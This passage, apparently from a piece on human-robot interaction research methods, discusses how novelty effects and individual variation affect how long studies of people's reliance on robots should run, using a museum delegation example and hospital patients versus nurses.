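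Researchers could continue a study until responses stop changing, but a flat average can hide changes in individual participants. Average delegation in the museum was 77% in both the second and third weeks, even though P1 had almost stopped delegating and P6's delegation was still rising. An update can also make responses start changing again. Hata and colleagues note that in research on large displays and virtual-reality learning, novelty effects were strongest just after a system was introduced or when it was modified.

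The number of times a person meets a robot may matter more than the number of weeks that pass. A patient who sees a hospital robot twice during a short stay will never get past the first impression, so a study of patients can be brief. Nurses on the same ward may meet it 20 times a day, so the hospital should track how much they rely on it for several months, and measure this again whenever the robot gets new software or a new task.
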